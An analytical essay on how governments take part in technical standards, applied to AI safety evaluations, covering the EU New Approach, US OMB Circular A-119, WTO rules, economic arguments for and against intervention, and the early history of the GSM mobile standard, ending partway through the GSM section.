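# Government involvement in technical standards and in AI safety evaluation standards

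## Technical standards, AI evaluations and the ways a government can take part

A technical standard is a written specification, method or requirement meant for common and repeated use. Standards fix the size of A4 paper and let one charger work with many phones (ABC Color, *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos*, 2026). They also cover grades of steel and ways of sampling drinking water. Private organisations write most standards, in committees where engineers from the companies concerned do much of the work. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Governments usually leave the work to the committees, but tend to join in when they see a larger interest at stake, such as defence, energy supply, financial stability or the fortunes of a national industry.

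Since late 2023, several governments have also set up bodies to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. This testing raises the usual questions about standards: who should write the method, who should apply it, and who should decide which results are bad enough to act on.

In Circular A-119, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016) gives US federal agencies a broad definition of a standard. It includes definitions of terms, dimensions, materials, test methods, sampling procedures, data formats and management practices, but excludes codes of ethics and rules of personal conduct. Under this definition, a document that specifies how to test a model for hacking ability would be a standard, but a company's published AI principles would not.

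### Five kinds of standard

Standards differ in what they are for. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, uses a scheme by Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann with five kinds:

- Terminology standards fix what words and symbols mean. The small washtub and iron on a clothes label are an everyday case.
- Interface or compatibility standards make separately built things work together, as paper and printers do.
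- Measurement and test-method standards fix how to find a quantity. Fuel consumption figures for two cars are comparable only if both cars drove the same route at the same speeds.
- Performance standards add a required result. A bicycle helmet, for instance, has to keep the shock to the head below a stated limit when it falls from a stated height.
- Process and management standards concern how an organisation runs itself, such as the records a food factory keeps so that it can trace a bad batch.

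Fort groups measurement and performance together when discussing advanced AI, because the two overlap there. For questions about government, it seems better to separate them. How to measure a shock to the head is largely a matter for engineers, whereas setting the limit means deciding how much risk people should bear. OMB similarly says that agencies can ordinarily give less scrutiny to standards for terms, units and test methods that rest mainly on empirical work than to standards that depend on less objective factors.

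Any of the five kinds can be performance-based or prescriptive. A performance-based requirement states the result and leaves the method open, while a prescriptive one states the design, the materials or the way of building. In *The Government at the Standards Bazaar* (Baird, 2007), Stacy Baird, a former adviser in the US Senate, explains that a performance-based standard could require an engine to run on petrol with an octane rating between 86 and 92. A General Motors piston engine and a Mazda rotary engine would both meet it. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance-based requirements where they can, because such requirements leave room for designs nobody has thought of yet.

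### From committee draft to binding rule

The two best-known international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private, and their members are national standards organisations and committees, whose delegations have equal votes. According to Fort, the members choose the subjects of standards, not ISO or IEC. A member proposes a standard, the other members approve the proposal, and a committee then drafts the text. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they may start earlier. ISO and IEC get part of their income from selling standards, so most of their standards are behind a paywall.

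Three organisations develop standards in Europe: CEN for most sectors, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. The people who write the technical content come from industry, public authorities, consumer and environmental groups, trade unions and universities, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). A European standard takes six years on average.

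A committee standard differs from a specification that one company has posted on its website in how it is produced. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reserves the term "voluntary consensus standard" for the product of a process with five features. Interested parties can take part on equal terms. No single interest dominates. Members get notice of meetings, time to study drafts and a fair hearing for objections. There is a way to appeal. The committee decides by consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. Under the World Trade Organization's treaty, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, standards bodies that accept its code of good practice must also give outsiders at least 60 days to comment on a draft, unless an urgent problem of safety, health or the environment requires a shorter period.

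The finished document binds nobody by itself. It can become binding in four ways:

1. By law. A regulator cites the standard in a regulation, or copies its text, and compliance becomes a legal duty.
2. By procurement. A public authority writes the standard into its tenders, and whoever wants the order has to meet it. The sums are large: public buying in the EU came to about €2.5 trillion in 2025, around 15% of its gross domestic product, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU proposes simpler public tender rules, ‘Buy European’ criteria* (2026).
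3. By private contract. A carmaker can require every supplier of brake parts to follow a given standard, and a supplier that signs has to comply.
4. By liability. When a product injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the maker took reasonable care. A maker who ignored a standard that the rest of the industry follows will find that harder to show, even where no statute mentions the standard.

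Each route raises the question of how to prove that requirements are met. Conformity assessment is the general name for showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. It includes testing, inspection and certification by an outside laboratory, as well as the supplier's own declaration, which is the cheapest and least independent form. Accreditation is a check that the laboratory itself is competent.

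### What an AI safety evaluation is

An AI safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities or tendencies, or of whether its safeguards hold. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes such tests as central to the aims of the first government AI safety institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan. It lists misuse for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological harm as the typical risks.

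Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into computers. She sets up 40 practice machines, each with a security flaw and a secret line of text behind it. She gives the model access to a command line and asks it to find the text. If the model returns the right line, it has broken into that machine. An evaluation standard for this test could specify four things.

A standard for AI evaluations might first specify the set of tasks. A "hacking test" could use forty machines with beginners' security mistakes or forty that would each take a professional a week to break into, and the two sets would measure different abilities. The standard might also require the tester to keep the tasks secret, because a model trained on the solutions may repeat them instead of working them out.

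Results also depend on how the tester prompts and equips the model. A model that can only chat will do worse than the same model with hacking tools, a long time limit and a prompt that a specialist has refined over weeks. The test measures the model's safeguards if its trained refusals are switched on, and what the model could do for someone who had got round those safeguards if they are switched off.

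Scoring can matter just as much, because two honest laboratories could report very different figures for the same model if they allow different numbers of attempts. If the model has a 10% chance of breaking into any given machine on each attempt, and attempts are independent, its expected score with one attempt per machine is 10%, or 4 machines out of 40. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success on each machine is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, which gives an expected score of 26 machines. In practice the gap would often be smaller, because a model that fails for lack of a piece of knowledge will fail again for the same reason.

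The threshold comes last. It is the result at which a duty, restriction or designation begins to apply. If a model that breaks into half the machines may not go on general sale, the model in the example passes under the one-attempt rule and fails under the ten-attempt rule. A threshold therefore means little until somebody has fixed the other three.

In the terms used for ordinary products, the task set, prompting and scoring belong to a test-method standard, and adding a threshold makes it a performance standard. A committee can leave the threshold to others. But the method also involves judgement, because how much help to give the model depends on which attacker the tester has in mind, such as a teenager or a hostile army's cyber unit. OMB's advice that empirical test methods need less scrutiny therefore fits AI evaluation standards somewhat awkwardly.

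### Forms of government involvement

The table lists the ways governments can take part in any of this, roughly in order from the one that leaves the most to private choice to the one that leaves the least.

| Form | What the government does |
|---|---|
| Research and measurement | Pays for or carries out the science that a committee needs, such as trial runs of a test method |
| Convening | Brings companies, researchers and users together and hosts the work |
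| Sitting on committees | Sends officials who argue, draft and vote like other members |
| Buying | Makes a standard a condition of its own purchases |
| Requesting | Asks a standards body to write a standard on a given subject |
| Endorsing | Recognises a finished standard as good enough for a legal purpose |
| Drafting | Writes the document itself |
| Mandating | Makes compliance a legal duty |

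The weaker forms of involvement are routine in the United States. The support that OMB says agencies may give includes grants, hosting meetings, secretarial help, cooperative testing and staff time. Officials on a committee may vote and may serve as chair. OMB wants them to participate as equals with the other members and to avoid even the appearance of undue influence. It adds that an agency's presence does not mean that it endorses the committee's decisions. OMB describes cases where the federal government leads or convenes the work as exceptional, so convening is less routine than its place in the table suggests.

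Requesting and endorsing standards are mostly European practices. The European Commission used to issue standardisation "mandates", which ordered a standards body to write a standard but placed no duty on companies. Drafting has a long history in the United States, where Department of Defense engineers wrote military specifications for contractors. OMB calls any standard the government writes for its own use a "government-unique standard".

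The order is only approximate. A large buyer can move an industry further than a non-binding government draft can. People also disagree about where involvement becomes intervention. Baird uses "intervention" only for cases in which a government establishes or imposes a standard that the market has not developed or approved. This excludes joining a committee, buying, and writing an industry's existing standard into the rules. When a government has to intervene, Baird would have it begin with incentives, then use its weight as a buyer and potential regulator, and keep to market practice as far as possible. Baird wrote the article while consulting for Microsoft, which had an obvious interest in the question, and covered only information technology. The distinction between adopting a standard and inventing one is still useful, because a government that mandates an industry's own standard does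 much less of the technical work than one that writes its own.

### Four roles: writing, running, setting the threshold, enforcing

To work out who holds power over the result of a test, it helps to ask separately who wrote the test, who runs it, who set the threshold and who acts on the outcome. Knowing the form of government involvement does not settle who holds that power.

For a toy sold in the EU, a committee at CEN writes the test, and the manufacturer may run it or pay a laboratory to do so. A national authority enforces the result through spot checks in shops and, if necessary, by taking the toy off the market. It is harder to say who sets the threshold. The law may require only that the toy be safe, and the figure that separates safe toys from unsafe ones is then likely to be in the standard, set by a private committee.

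American policy divides responsibility between regulators and private standards committees differently, at least on paper. OMB leaves agencies full authority to decide what level of risk is acceptable and how much protection the public should have. It encourages them to consider the committees' consensus standards for test methods, sampling procedures and protocols.

People often confuse these roles when they talk about AI. The phrase "standard-setting" can mean writing a test method or deciding what result a company must achieve. Araujo and colleagues distinguish "developing" standards, as the American and Japanese institutes were doing in 2024 by drawing up standardised procedures, from "setting" standards that feed into regulation, as in the EU. They also list a lack of regulatory powers among the defining features of the first institutes. The US AI Safety Institute, which the government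 renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, could run a test and publish the score, but it could not keep a model off the market. The EU's AI Office has regulatory powers as well as an evaluation role.

One organisation can hold several roles, and some combinations are worrying. A developer that writes the test, runs it and sets its own threshold is judging its own work, much as a manufacturer does with a supplier's declaration. People accept that for many low-risk goods, but it may not be acceptable for a model that might help someone make a weapon. Giving every role to the government would not ensure independence either, because a government may want a domestic product to pass. Araujo and colleagues report a related worry among critics of the first AI safety institutes that close relations with the companies, though productive, might affect the institutes'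 impartiality.

### The legal defaults

Existing rules in the United States, in the EU and among WTO members in general favour standards written by outside bodies. A government that wants a larger role in standards starts from these rules.

The United States has the most direct rule. Section 12(d) of the U.S. Congress' *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1995) requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. Agencies must also consult those bodies, and must take part in their work where this serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may use something else only if using such a standard would be inconsistent with law "or otherwise impractical", and its head must send an explanation to OMB, which reports the explanations to Congress every year. The U.S. Department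 of Energy, on its page *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, describes the intended change as one in which agencies go from developing internal standards to being customers of external ones.

Agencies have considerable discretion in applying this duty. In the 2016 revision of Circular A-119, OMB interprets "impractical" broadly, to include cases where a standard would fail to serve the agency's needs or would be less useful than another. Each agency makes that judgement for itself. In effect, the Act requires agencies to comply or explain. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, which is likely in a new field such as AI evaluation, an agency may use a document from elsewhere, ask a standards organisation to write one, or develop its own. But if a consensus body is likely to finish a suitable standard in time, OMB says the agency should join or follow that work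 rather than start a rival text.

The WTO agreement distinguishes a "standard", which is voluntary, from a "technical regulation", which is mandatory. WTO members have agreed that their technical regulations will not restrict trade more than is necessary to meet a legitimate objective, such as national security or human health and safety. Where a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, members must use it as a basis for their regulations unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A regulation that pursues one of the objectives listed in the agreement and accords with international standards is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another member can rebut this. Like OMB, the WTO prefers performance requirements to design requirements.

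The treaty does not cover specifications that governments draw up for their own purchases. These fall under a separate agreement on procurement, which gives a defence ministry more freedom in writing requirements for its suppliers. The treaty also excludes services. Many customers use an AI model over the internet and never receive a copy, which looks more like a service than a product, so it is unclear how far the treaty would govern rules for testing such a model.

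The European arrangement dates from 1985. Until then the European Community had tried to harmonise products through detailed directives, often one product at a time, and its governments wanted to halt the spread of such texts. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), they agreed on a division of labour with four principles:

1. Legislation contains only the essential requirements, such as those on safety.
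2. Standards organisations write the technical specifications that manufacturers need in order to meet those requirements.
3. The specifications remain voluntary.
4. National authorities must presume that a product which follows a harmonised standard meets the essential requirements.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body has written at the Commission's request and that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. It is attractive to manufacturers because products that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer may meet the law in another way, but must then prove that the product complies, and the resolution called for an independent body to attest to this. Public authorities kept several means of control. The Commission steers the work through its requests. If a member state or the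 Commission objects that a standard falls short of the legal requirements, the Commission can withdraw the citation. A member state can also take a dangerous product off the market even when its paperwork is in order.

About 3,650 of the 27,000 European standards in force have this status, by ABC Color's count. They are important despite their small share because they give content to legislation, and the EU's AI Act relies on the same mechanism. A known weakness of this mechanism is that a law can take effect while companies are still waiting for the standards that would show them how to comply.

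On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four. According to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* in The Brussels Times, the proposal would set firmer deadlines, give other standards organisations a role where a need is urgent or highly specialised, and clarify the rules on "common specifications", a fallback for when full standards are not ready. The Commission also wants the power to limit the role of non-EU organisations in sensitive fields such as defence. Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the proposal. If they do, the private standards bodies will keep most of the work, but the Commission will have more ways to bypass them.

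### Two hard cases

The line between a voluntary standard and a binding rule is often less clear in practice than in the WTO's definitions, particularly in two situations.

Voluntary standards can become obligatory in practice. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency, in *The New Approach in Setting Product Standards*, observed that proving compliance without following a harmonised standard was so burdensome that distributors often rejected products that did not follow it. Manufacturers therefore had little choice but to use the standard, even though the law did not require it. A government guide can have the same effect. If judges come to treat it as the measure of reasonable care, or if large customers ask for it in every contract, companies will follow it as they would a regulation, even if the officials who wrote it have no power to enforce it. The voluntary AI guidance from NIST,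 the US standards institute, could be used in this way.

Under the definitions above, such a document is still a standard, which the government has drafted or endorsed but not mandated. That description is legally correct but a poor guide to the document's effect. The four roles describe the situation better because they include enforcement, which distributors, customers or courts are carrying out. A document's legal status and its practical force therefore need to be assessed separately, and its practical force depends on what happens to a company that departs from the text.

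The reverse happens when a legislature or regulator copies a private standard into law. Suppose a committee has written a test for smoke alarms, including the number of seconds within which the alarm must sound, and a housing regulator adopts the text word for word. The wording stays the same, but in WTO terms the standard has become a technical regulation. The government has made the test mandatory without drafting it. It has also adopted a time limit that it did not choose, unless it examined the number of seconds and reached its own decision.

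Copying also ties the law to one edition, so when the committee revises its text, the regulation still refers to the old version until somebody amends it. OMB therefore asks agencies to review such references every three to five years. That interval would be far too long in a field where a test can go out of date within months.

Access is a more basic problem, since people should be able to read the law they have to obey, and many standards are for sale. The United States compromises by requiring that standards incorporated into regulations be "reasonably available" to those affected, and OMB encourages agencies to work with publishers on free read-only copies or low prices. European courts have gone further, holding that standards that EU legislation refers to are part of EU law and must be available free of charge, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*. The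 Commission's 2026 proposal would put all of the roughly 3,650 harmonised standards online for free.

After those rulings, a harmonised standard is part of the law but is not binding, because a company can prove by other means that its product complies. Free access also reduces the income of the organisations that write the standards. If public money has to replace that income, governments will gain a larger role in standards bodies without having intended to.

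## Why governments step in, and why they are advised not to

According to *Bringing the Public Interest into Standard Setting*, leaving standards to private committees rests on two assumptions: that private standards follow the market closely and so give the most economic value, and that the government has no more stake in the result than any other user. Each of the five common arguments for a larger government role contradicts at least one of these assumptions. Much of the economics behind these arguments comes from telephones, computers and televisions, where a product is worth little unless it works with other people's products.

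### Failed coordination

Suppose two companies are building charging points for electric cars, and each has designed its own plug. Drivers will buy electric cars in large numbers only if one plug fits everywhere. Each company wants its own plug to be the common one because its factories already make it. The table gives the profits, with the first company's profit first.

| | Second company picks plug A | Second company picks plug B |
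|---|---|---|
| First company picks plug A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First company picks plug B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The argument for government involvement starts with two companies that must each choose a plug without knowing what the other will choose. Both do better with either common plug than with two different ones, but they disagree about which plug it should be. They may therefore fail to match even though both want to, and anyone who can publicly name one plug, such as a government, leaves both better off.

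How often the companies fail to match depends on how they choose. If neither can guess the other's choice, game theorists look for a "mixed equilibrium", in which each chooses at random and neither can do better by changing only its own odds. If the second company picks plug A with probability q, the first expects 3q from plug A and 2(1 − q) from plug B. The first will choose at random only if these are equal, which happens when q is 0.4. By the same reasoning, the first company picks plug A with probability 0.6. The probability that both pick A is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the probability that both pick B is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so they match 48% of the time. Each company's expected payoff is 0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.2.

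If the government names plug A, the first company gets 3 and the second gets 2. If it names plug B, the figures are reversed. Even the company that doesn't get its preferred plug gets 2, well above 1.2. The government needs no penalties, because a company that expects its rival to use plug A would get nothing by using plug B. The government also needs to know very little, and could choose by tossing a coin.

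The main objection to government involvement is that a private committee can also choose between competing standards. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared two ways of arriving at a compatibility standard. In a committee, companies negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In the market, they coordinate without negotiating if one company commits to a standard first and the others follow. In Farrell and Saloner's model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it does better overall even after accounting for the delay. A hybrid, in which companies negotiate but can also commit to a standard on their own, does better still.

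The plug example, whose figures are not Farrell and Saloner's, suggests why a committee can still be worthwhile despite delays. Each company can hold out in the hope that the other will give in, but every month of waiting costs them both money. A company that gives in at once gets 2. If each company is equally willing to hold out, it must expect about 2 from doing so. The delay cancels out the extra gain from winning, but 2 is still better than the 1.2 each company could expect from choosing blindly.

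Committees do worse when a powerful company prefers incompatibility. Greenstein (1994), in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors*, gives the example of IBM, which sold computers that used its own character code, EBCDIC, instead of the standard code, ASCII. Naming a standard would not have been enough, because IBM preferred incompatibility. Greenstein also describes how the companies behind the Unix operating system split into two consortia, each with its own standard, although users' needs hardly seemed different enough to justify two.

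In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a long survey of the economics, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) conclude that dominant firms are often biased towards incompatibility because it keeps customers away from rivals. They most favour governments making compatibility easier, for instance by giving competitors a right to connect to a telephone network. But they accept that governments should sometimes mandate a standard, and cite Besen and Johnson's study of AM stereo radio, which argued that the government's failure to choose a standard splintered the market.

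### Standards as public goods

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. Street lighting is a familiar example. The argument that standards belong in this class runs as follows:

1. Any number of companies can use a test method without wearing it out.
2. Whoever pays to develop it cannot easily charge everyone who benefits.
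3. Companies pay only for work that brings them a return.
4. Markets therefore produce too few standards, or produce them too late, and the government should pay for some of the work.

Suppose a reliable test method costs 12 to develop and is worth 3 to each of ten companies. The method is worth 30 in total, but no company would pay for it alone. Five companies could split the cost and gain 0.6 each, but each would gain the full 3 if five others paid instead.

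A standard work on this subject is the economist Charles Kindleberger's "Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods" (1983, reprinted in *The Economics of Standards*). Greenstein cites it for the conclusion that unrestricted markets undersupply standards. As Kindleberger's title implies, standards fall into different classes. Everyone can use the metre, a pallet size mainly serves the freight trade, and a company's private connector may serve only that company. Tassey's *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets* (1999) similarly describes standards as technical infrastructure with "considerable public good content". Tassey was an economist at NIST, whose budget depends partly on governments accepting this argument.

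The objection to the public goods argument is that people can often be made to pay for standards. ISO and IEC sell theirs, and a company that holds a patent on the technology in a standard can charge royalties. Companies also send engineers to committees at their own expense so that they can shape the text. The shortage of standards may therefore be smaller than the theory suggests, and the larger problem may be whose interests they serve. The argument also justifies only government spending, such as paying for research into a test method, and gives no reason for a government to choose the standard or make it compulsory.

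### Harm to third parties

Suppose the developer of a boiler, a medicine or an AI model can test it thoroughly at a cost of 4. The test would catch faults that would otherwise cost the developer 1 in repairs and refunds, and other people 10 in injuries and damage.

The argument for government involvement has three premises. The developer pays for the test, most of the benefit goes to outsiders, and developers decide which test becomes the standard. If a thorough test costs the developer 4 and is worth 1 to the developer and 10 to outsiders, society gains 1 + 10 − 4 = 7, but the developer loses 3 (1 − 4 = −3). A committee of such developers will therefore choose a weaker test. Under this argument, the government has to change either who decides or what the decision costs them.

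A good convenor can't solve the developers' problem as one could for the plug companies, which wanted to agree, only needed to choose a common standard, and had no reason to ignore it afterwards. The developers may readily agree on the weak test. But if consumer groups got onto the committee and the thorough test became the standard, each developer would still save 3 by ignoring it, even if every other developer complied.

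Somebody therefore has to change the developer's payoffs by more than 3. A fine or a subsidy could do this, as could a government contract that is worth more than 3 in profit and open only to developers who run the thorough test. Liability could also do it, if courts made the developer pay for more than 30% of the damage to outsiders. Each of these requires powers or money that a convenor does not have.

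Environmental policy provides some evidence that such measures work. *The Role of Standards in Eco-innovation* (Vollebergh and van der Werf, 2013) says that scrubbers, catalysts and incineration plants would not have existed without environmental standards. These devices mostly benefit people who breathe the air near a factory or road, and do little for whoever pays for them.

The main objection is that a government may not know whether the figure of 10 is right. If the thorough test saved outsiders only 2, society would lose 1 by requiring it. The developers may know the right figure, but they have reason to give a low one. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, points out that companies produce useful information when they try to influence a regulator, and pay for it themselves because they expect to benefit. A regulator that shuts them out of rule-making may follow the public's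 priorities more closely but know less about the facts.

Another objection is that the government could tax the damage instead of specifying a test, and let each company find the cheapest way to avoid causing it. Economists have usually preferred taxes, but Vollebergh and van der Werf argue that which is better depends on how each is designed, and that standards and taxes often work better together. In the example above, a tax would also require someone to measure the damage, which requires a different kind of standard.

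The coordination case and the third-party case thus need different amounts of government. Abbott and Snidal (2000) generalize this idea in *International "Standards" and International Governance*. In their framework, the mix of private and public rule-making varies with the kind of side effect that one party's choice has on others.

### Who wins in committees

The fourth argument is about capture, in which a body meant to serve many interests comes to serve a few. Its first premise is that a standard moves money between companies, so they will spend money to shape it. The second is that influence on a committee comes from engineers' time, technical knowledge and skill with procedure, and established companies have more of all three than users or newcomers do. A committee left to itself will therefore tend to favour established companies, and the government should correct the imbalance.

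According to Greenstein, users are scattered and many lack the expertise to follow the issues, while large firms can lend trained engineers to do the drafting. Insiders know the rules and can take a proposal to the committee most likely to accept it. Consensus rules also favour existing technology, and the resulting standard may make it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

A company's influence over international standards depends on its nationality as well as its size. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found that influence in private international rule-making depends a lot on how well a country's own standards organisations fit with the international body. European countries typically have one national organisation that feeds into ISO and IEC, so their companies hear of proposals early and can present a single position. American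 companies have to work through many competing organisations and are often at a disadvantage. Americans had the advantage in accounting standards, where the United States has a strong central body. A government could therefore help its companies by reorganising standards work at home, without writing any standards itself.

The objection to government intervention is that established companies can lobby a ministry as easily as a committee. Committees also have some protection already. Greenstein mentions antitrust lawyers, who watch for collusion, and engineers' professional ethics. Baird recommends that government and industry support credible consumer representatives, partly so that the government need not intervene later. That seems a sensible first step because it addresses the imbalance directly, but it does not help if the consumer representatives win the vote and the companies then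 ignore the standard.

### Advantage over other countries

A government may also want domestic technology to become the standard. If a foreign company's design is chosen, domestic companies have to redesign their products, perhaps pay royalties, and compete with a company that has been making the product for years. Foreign companies face these disadvantages if a domestic design is chosen. Supporters of intervention argue that governments can influence the outcome through research money, purchases and diplomacy, and should use these to promote domestic technology. They usually cite the European mobile phone standard GSM as a success.

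The argument is weaker if other governments reason the same way. If two governments replace the plug companies, with the same payoffs, each gets 2 by accepting the other's standard, 3 if its own wins, and nothing if both insist. Insisting is better than a certain 2 only if the chance that the other side gives way is greater than two in three. No authority can choose the standard for two governments, as a government could for the two companies. The WTO rules on using international standards reduce the problem, but they have exceptions, including one for national security. If both governments insist, the likely result is a trade dispute and two incompatible sets of products.

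### What the state knows, and when

The best-known argument against government choice concerns timing. The economic historian Paul David, whose work on standards policy includes *Some new standards for the economics of standardization in the information age* (1987), called this the problem of "narrow windows" and "blind giants". The window is the short time before many people have adopted a new technology, when a government can still steer it at little expense. The government is a giant during that time because one large order may decide the outcome, and it is blind because nobody yet knows how the competing designs will perform.

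A simple example shows why a government's chance to influence the choice of technology doesn't last. Users arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Each user gets a value of 2 from the technology she likes better and 0 from the other, plus 1 for every person already using the one she picks. If A's lead reaches three users, even someone who likes B better will choose A, and so will everyone after her. A government department could therefore have made every later user choose A by buying three units of it on the first day. Once A has a hundred users and B has none, the department would have to buy 99 units of B before new users who like B began to choose it. This example is a version of the economist Brian Arthur's model, in which users consider only how many others have already adopted each technology. Farrell and Klemperer note that the result becomes more complicated,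 but doesn't fundamentally change, when users have foresight.

This outcome is called lock-in. A technology stays in use because everyone else uses it, even if most people would be better off with another. Economists disagree about how common that is. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. David argued that early accidents had made an inferior layout standard, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence for a better layout was poor. Deirdre McCloskey asked why a company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch.

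David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, answered that McCloskey's test was circular because it assumes that markets correct their own failures. The most profitable choice for one firm, given what everyone else uses, may not be the best for all firms together. He also objected that the sceptics required only the other side to prove the size of the loss. His logical point seems right, but it does not show that any particular standard is inferior. Farrell and Klemperer say that case studies can hardly settle the matter.

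Lock-in can be used to argue for or against government involvement. If markets can settle on the wrong technology, a government might prevent it. But a government can also choose the wrong one, and a legal mandate removes the chance that a rival will displace it. Farrell and Klemperer therefore think the case for a mandate is strongest where technical progress is unlikely, as with weights and measures or the side of the road people drive on. They suggest that when the merits of competing designs are unclear, it can be better to let the market experiment for longer. But they also cite work by Cabral and Kretschmer in which it is ambiguous whether policy should hasten or delay lock-in.

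### Slowness and pressure

The most common complaint about standards committees, according to David and Monroe (1994) in *Standards development strategies under incomplete information*, is the long wait between assigning a task and publishing the result. Speed matters most when the technology is changing. Greenstein reports the criticism that ISDN, a set of standards for digital telephone lines, took so long that the technology had moved on before parts of it were ready. A government can set a deadline, but if it makes a standard compulsory, each revision has to go through a legal procedure as well as the technical one.

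Companies can also capture the state itself. Vollebergh and van der Werf warn that a government introducing a technology standard runs a serious risk of capture by a firm seeking a monopoly. The firm can gain a lot if it owns a patent on the chosen technology. Baird observes that when governments consider intervening, they are often responding to an industry's request, and that some of these requests come from one company or sector that wants its own solution to advance faster than another's.

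Baird gives four reasons why governments should be reluctant to mandate standards in information technology. First, the industries are experienced at writing standards. Second, American law and policy favour standards from the market. Third, trade agreements limit what governments may impose. Fourth, governments are rarely as well informed or as quick as the companies, so they are most likely to make mistakes in young, fast-moving markets.

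He then sorts cases into three groups. If a critical public interest cannot be met without a standard, the government should do what is necessary, though it should still prefer a standard developed by the market. If the interest is important but not critical, the government should consider a mandate only after a "significant and substantial" market failure, meaning that the lack of a standard has prevented the government from acting. It should also ask whether the industry has had a reasonable time to solve the problem. In all other cases, the government should stay out.

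Baird defines a standard here as a specification that lets information systems exchange data. His first reason is a good answer to the coordination argument, because experienced companies with many places to meet can usually find a common format. But it does little to answer the third-party argument, since experience gives a committee of developers no reason to choose a test that costs each of them 3. His fourth reason applies to safety tests as much as to data formats, because a government that knows little about a technology may require the wrong test.

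### When each theory expects intervention

Most of these arguments describe when a government would have a good reason to act. Using them to predict when governments will act requires assuming that governments tend to act on good reasons. The theory of state capture does not rely on that assumption.

| Theory | When governments should step in | What they should be seen doing |
|---|---|---|
| Failed coordination | Several designs compete and talks have stalled | Hosting talks or naming one design, with little need for penalties |
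| Public goods | Many would use a method but nobody will pay for it | Funding research and measurement |
| Third-party harm | Outsiders bear the damage, especially after a visible accident | Mandates, liability or conditions on purchases |
| Committee capture | Users or newcomers are losing to established firms | Paying for outside members or reviewing the text |
| Strategic advantage | A foreign design is close to winning | Backing a domestic design at home and abroad |
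| Blind giants | Early, with little knowledge, or late, with little effect | Choices they later regret, or expensive attempts to reverse the market |
| State capture | A well-organised company asks for help | Adopting that company's technology |

Some reasons for government involvement are hard to tell apart. A government that promotes a national company's patented design may be pursuing a strategy or may have given in to lobbying. Strong foreign sales would not settle the question, because a government that gave in to lobbying could still happen to back a successful design. Better evidence would be whether officials compared several domestic designs, and whether they dropped the company's design when it performed badly.

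None of the theories singles out defence, energy or finance. Third-party harm could explain intervention there, because a power cut or a bank failure hurts many people who had no part in the decision. In defence the state is also the main customer, so it suffers directly when equipment from two suppliers does not fit together. Both explanations imply that, within these fields, governments will leave standards alone where private coordination works and outsiders face little risk. Intervention in such cases would suggest that governments were seeking strategic advantage or responding to lobbying.

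## Standards set for industrial advantage

A government seeks industrial advantage from a standard when it backs a particular design to favor companies in its own country or region over those elsewhere. Those companies can gain sales, royalties or lower unit costs from making millions of the same part for one large market.

Setting a standard for industrial advantage differs from helping companies agree on one. In the earlier example of the two charging plugs, a government that only wanted agreement could pick either plug at random, but a government seeking advantage would have to reject a foreign design even if it worked equally well. Officials seldom admit to this motive, so the way they treat foreign companies that want to use the standard is better evidence of it.

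### GSM

GSM is the digital mobile phone standard that Europe developed in the 1980s. At the start of that decade, state telephone monopolies ran most European mobile networks, and a phone from one country usually did not work in another. In 1982 the Dutch and Nordic telephone administrations proposed using a newly available radio band for one common system. CEPT, the organisation of 26 European countries' telephone administrations, set up a committee to write the standard. Thomas Haug, the committee's first chairman, recalls in *The Road To GSM* (2007) that CEPT's members rarely agreed unanimously and often ignored its standards, and that people inside and outside the administrations doubted the project was realistic.

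The hardest choice was whether callers would share a few wide radio channels ("broadband") or many narrow ones ("narrowband"). At a meeting in Madeira in February 1987, the delegations split 13 to 2 in favour of narrowband. The two were France and West Germany, which had been developing both designs together. Their engineers preferred narrowband too, according to Haug, but their superiors preferred broadband, and politicians made the decision. In May, ministers from France, West Germany, Italy and Britain met in Bonn and accepted the majority's choice. The Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987* records that they also called for a formal agreement among operators.

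Two commitments followed within four months. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987) required member states to reserve the bands 905–914 and 950–959 MHz for the new service by 1 January 1991, and to plan for releasing the rest of 890–915 and 935–960 MHz as demand grew. The directive describes a digital service with "a common specification" that subscribers from any member state could use in all the others, but it does not name GSM.

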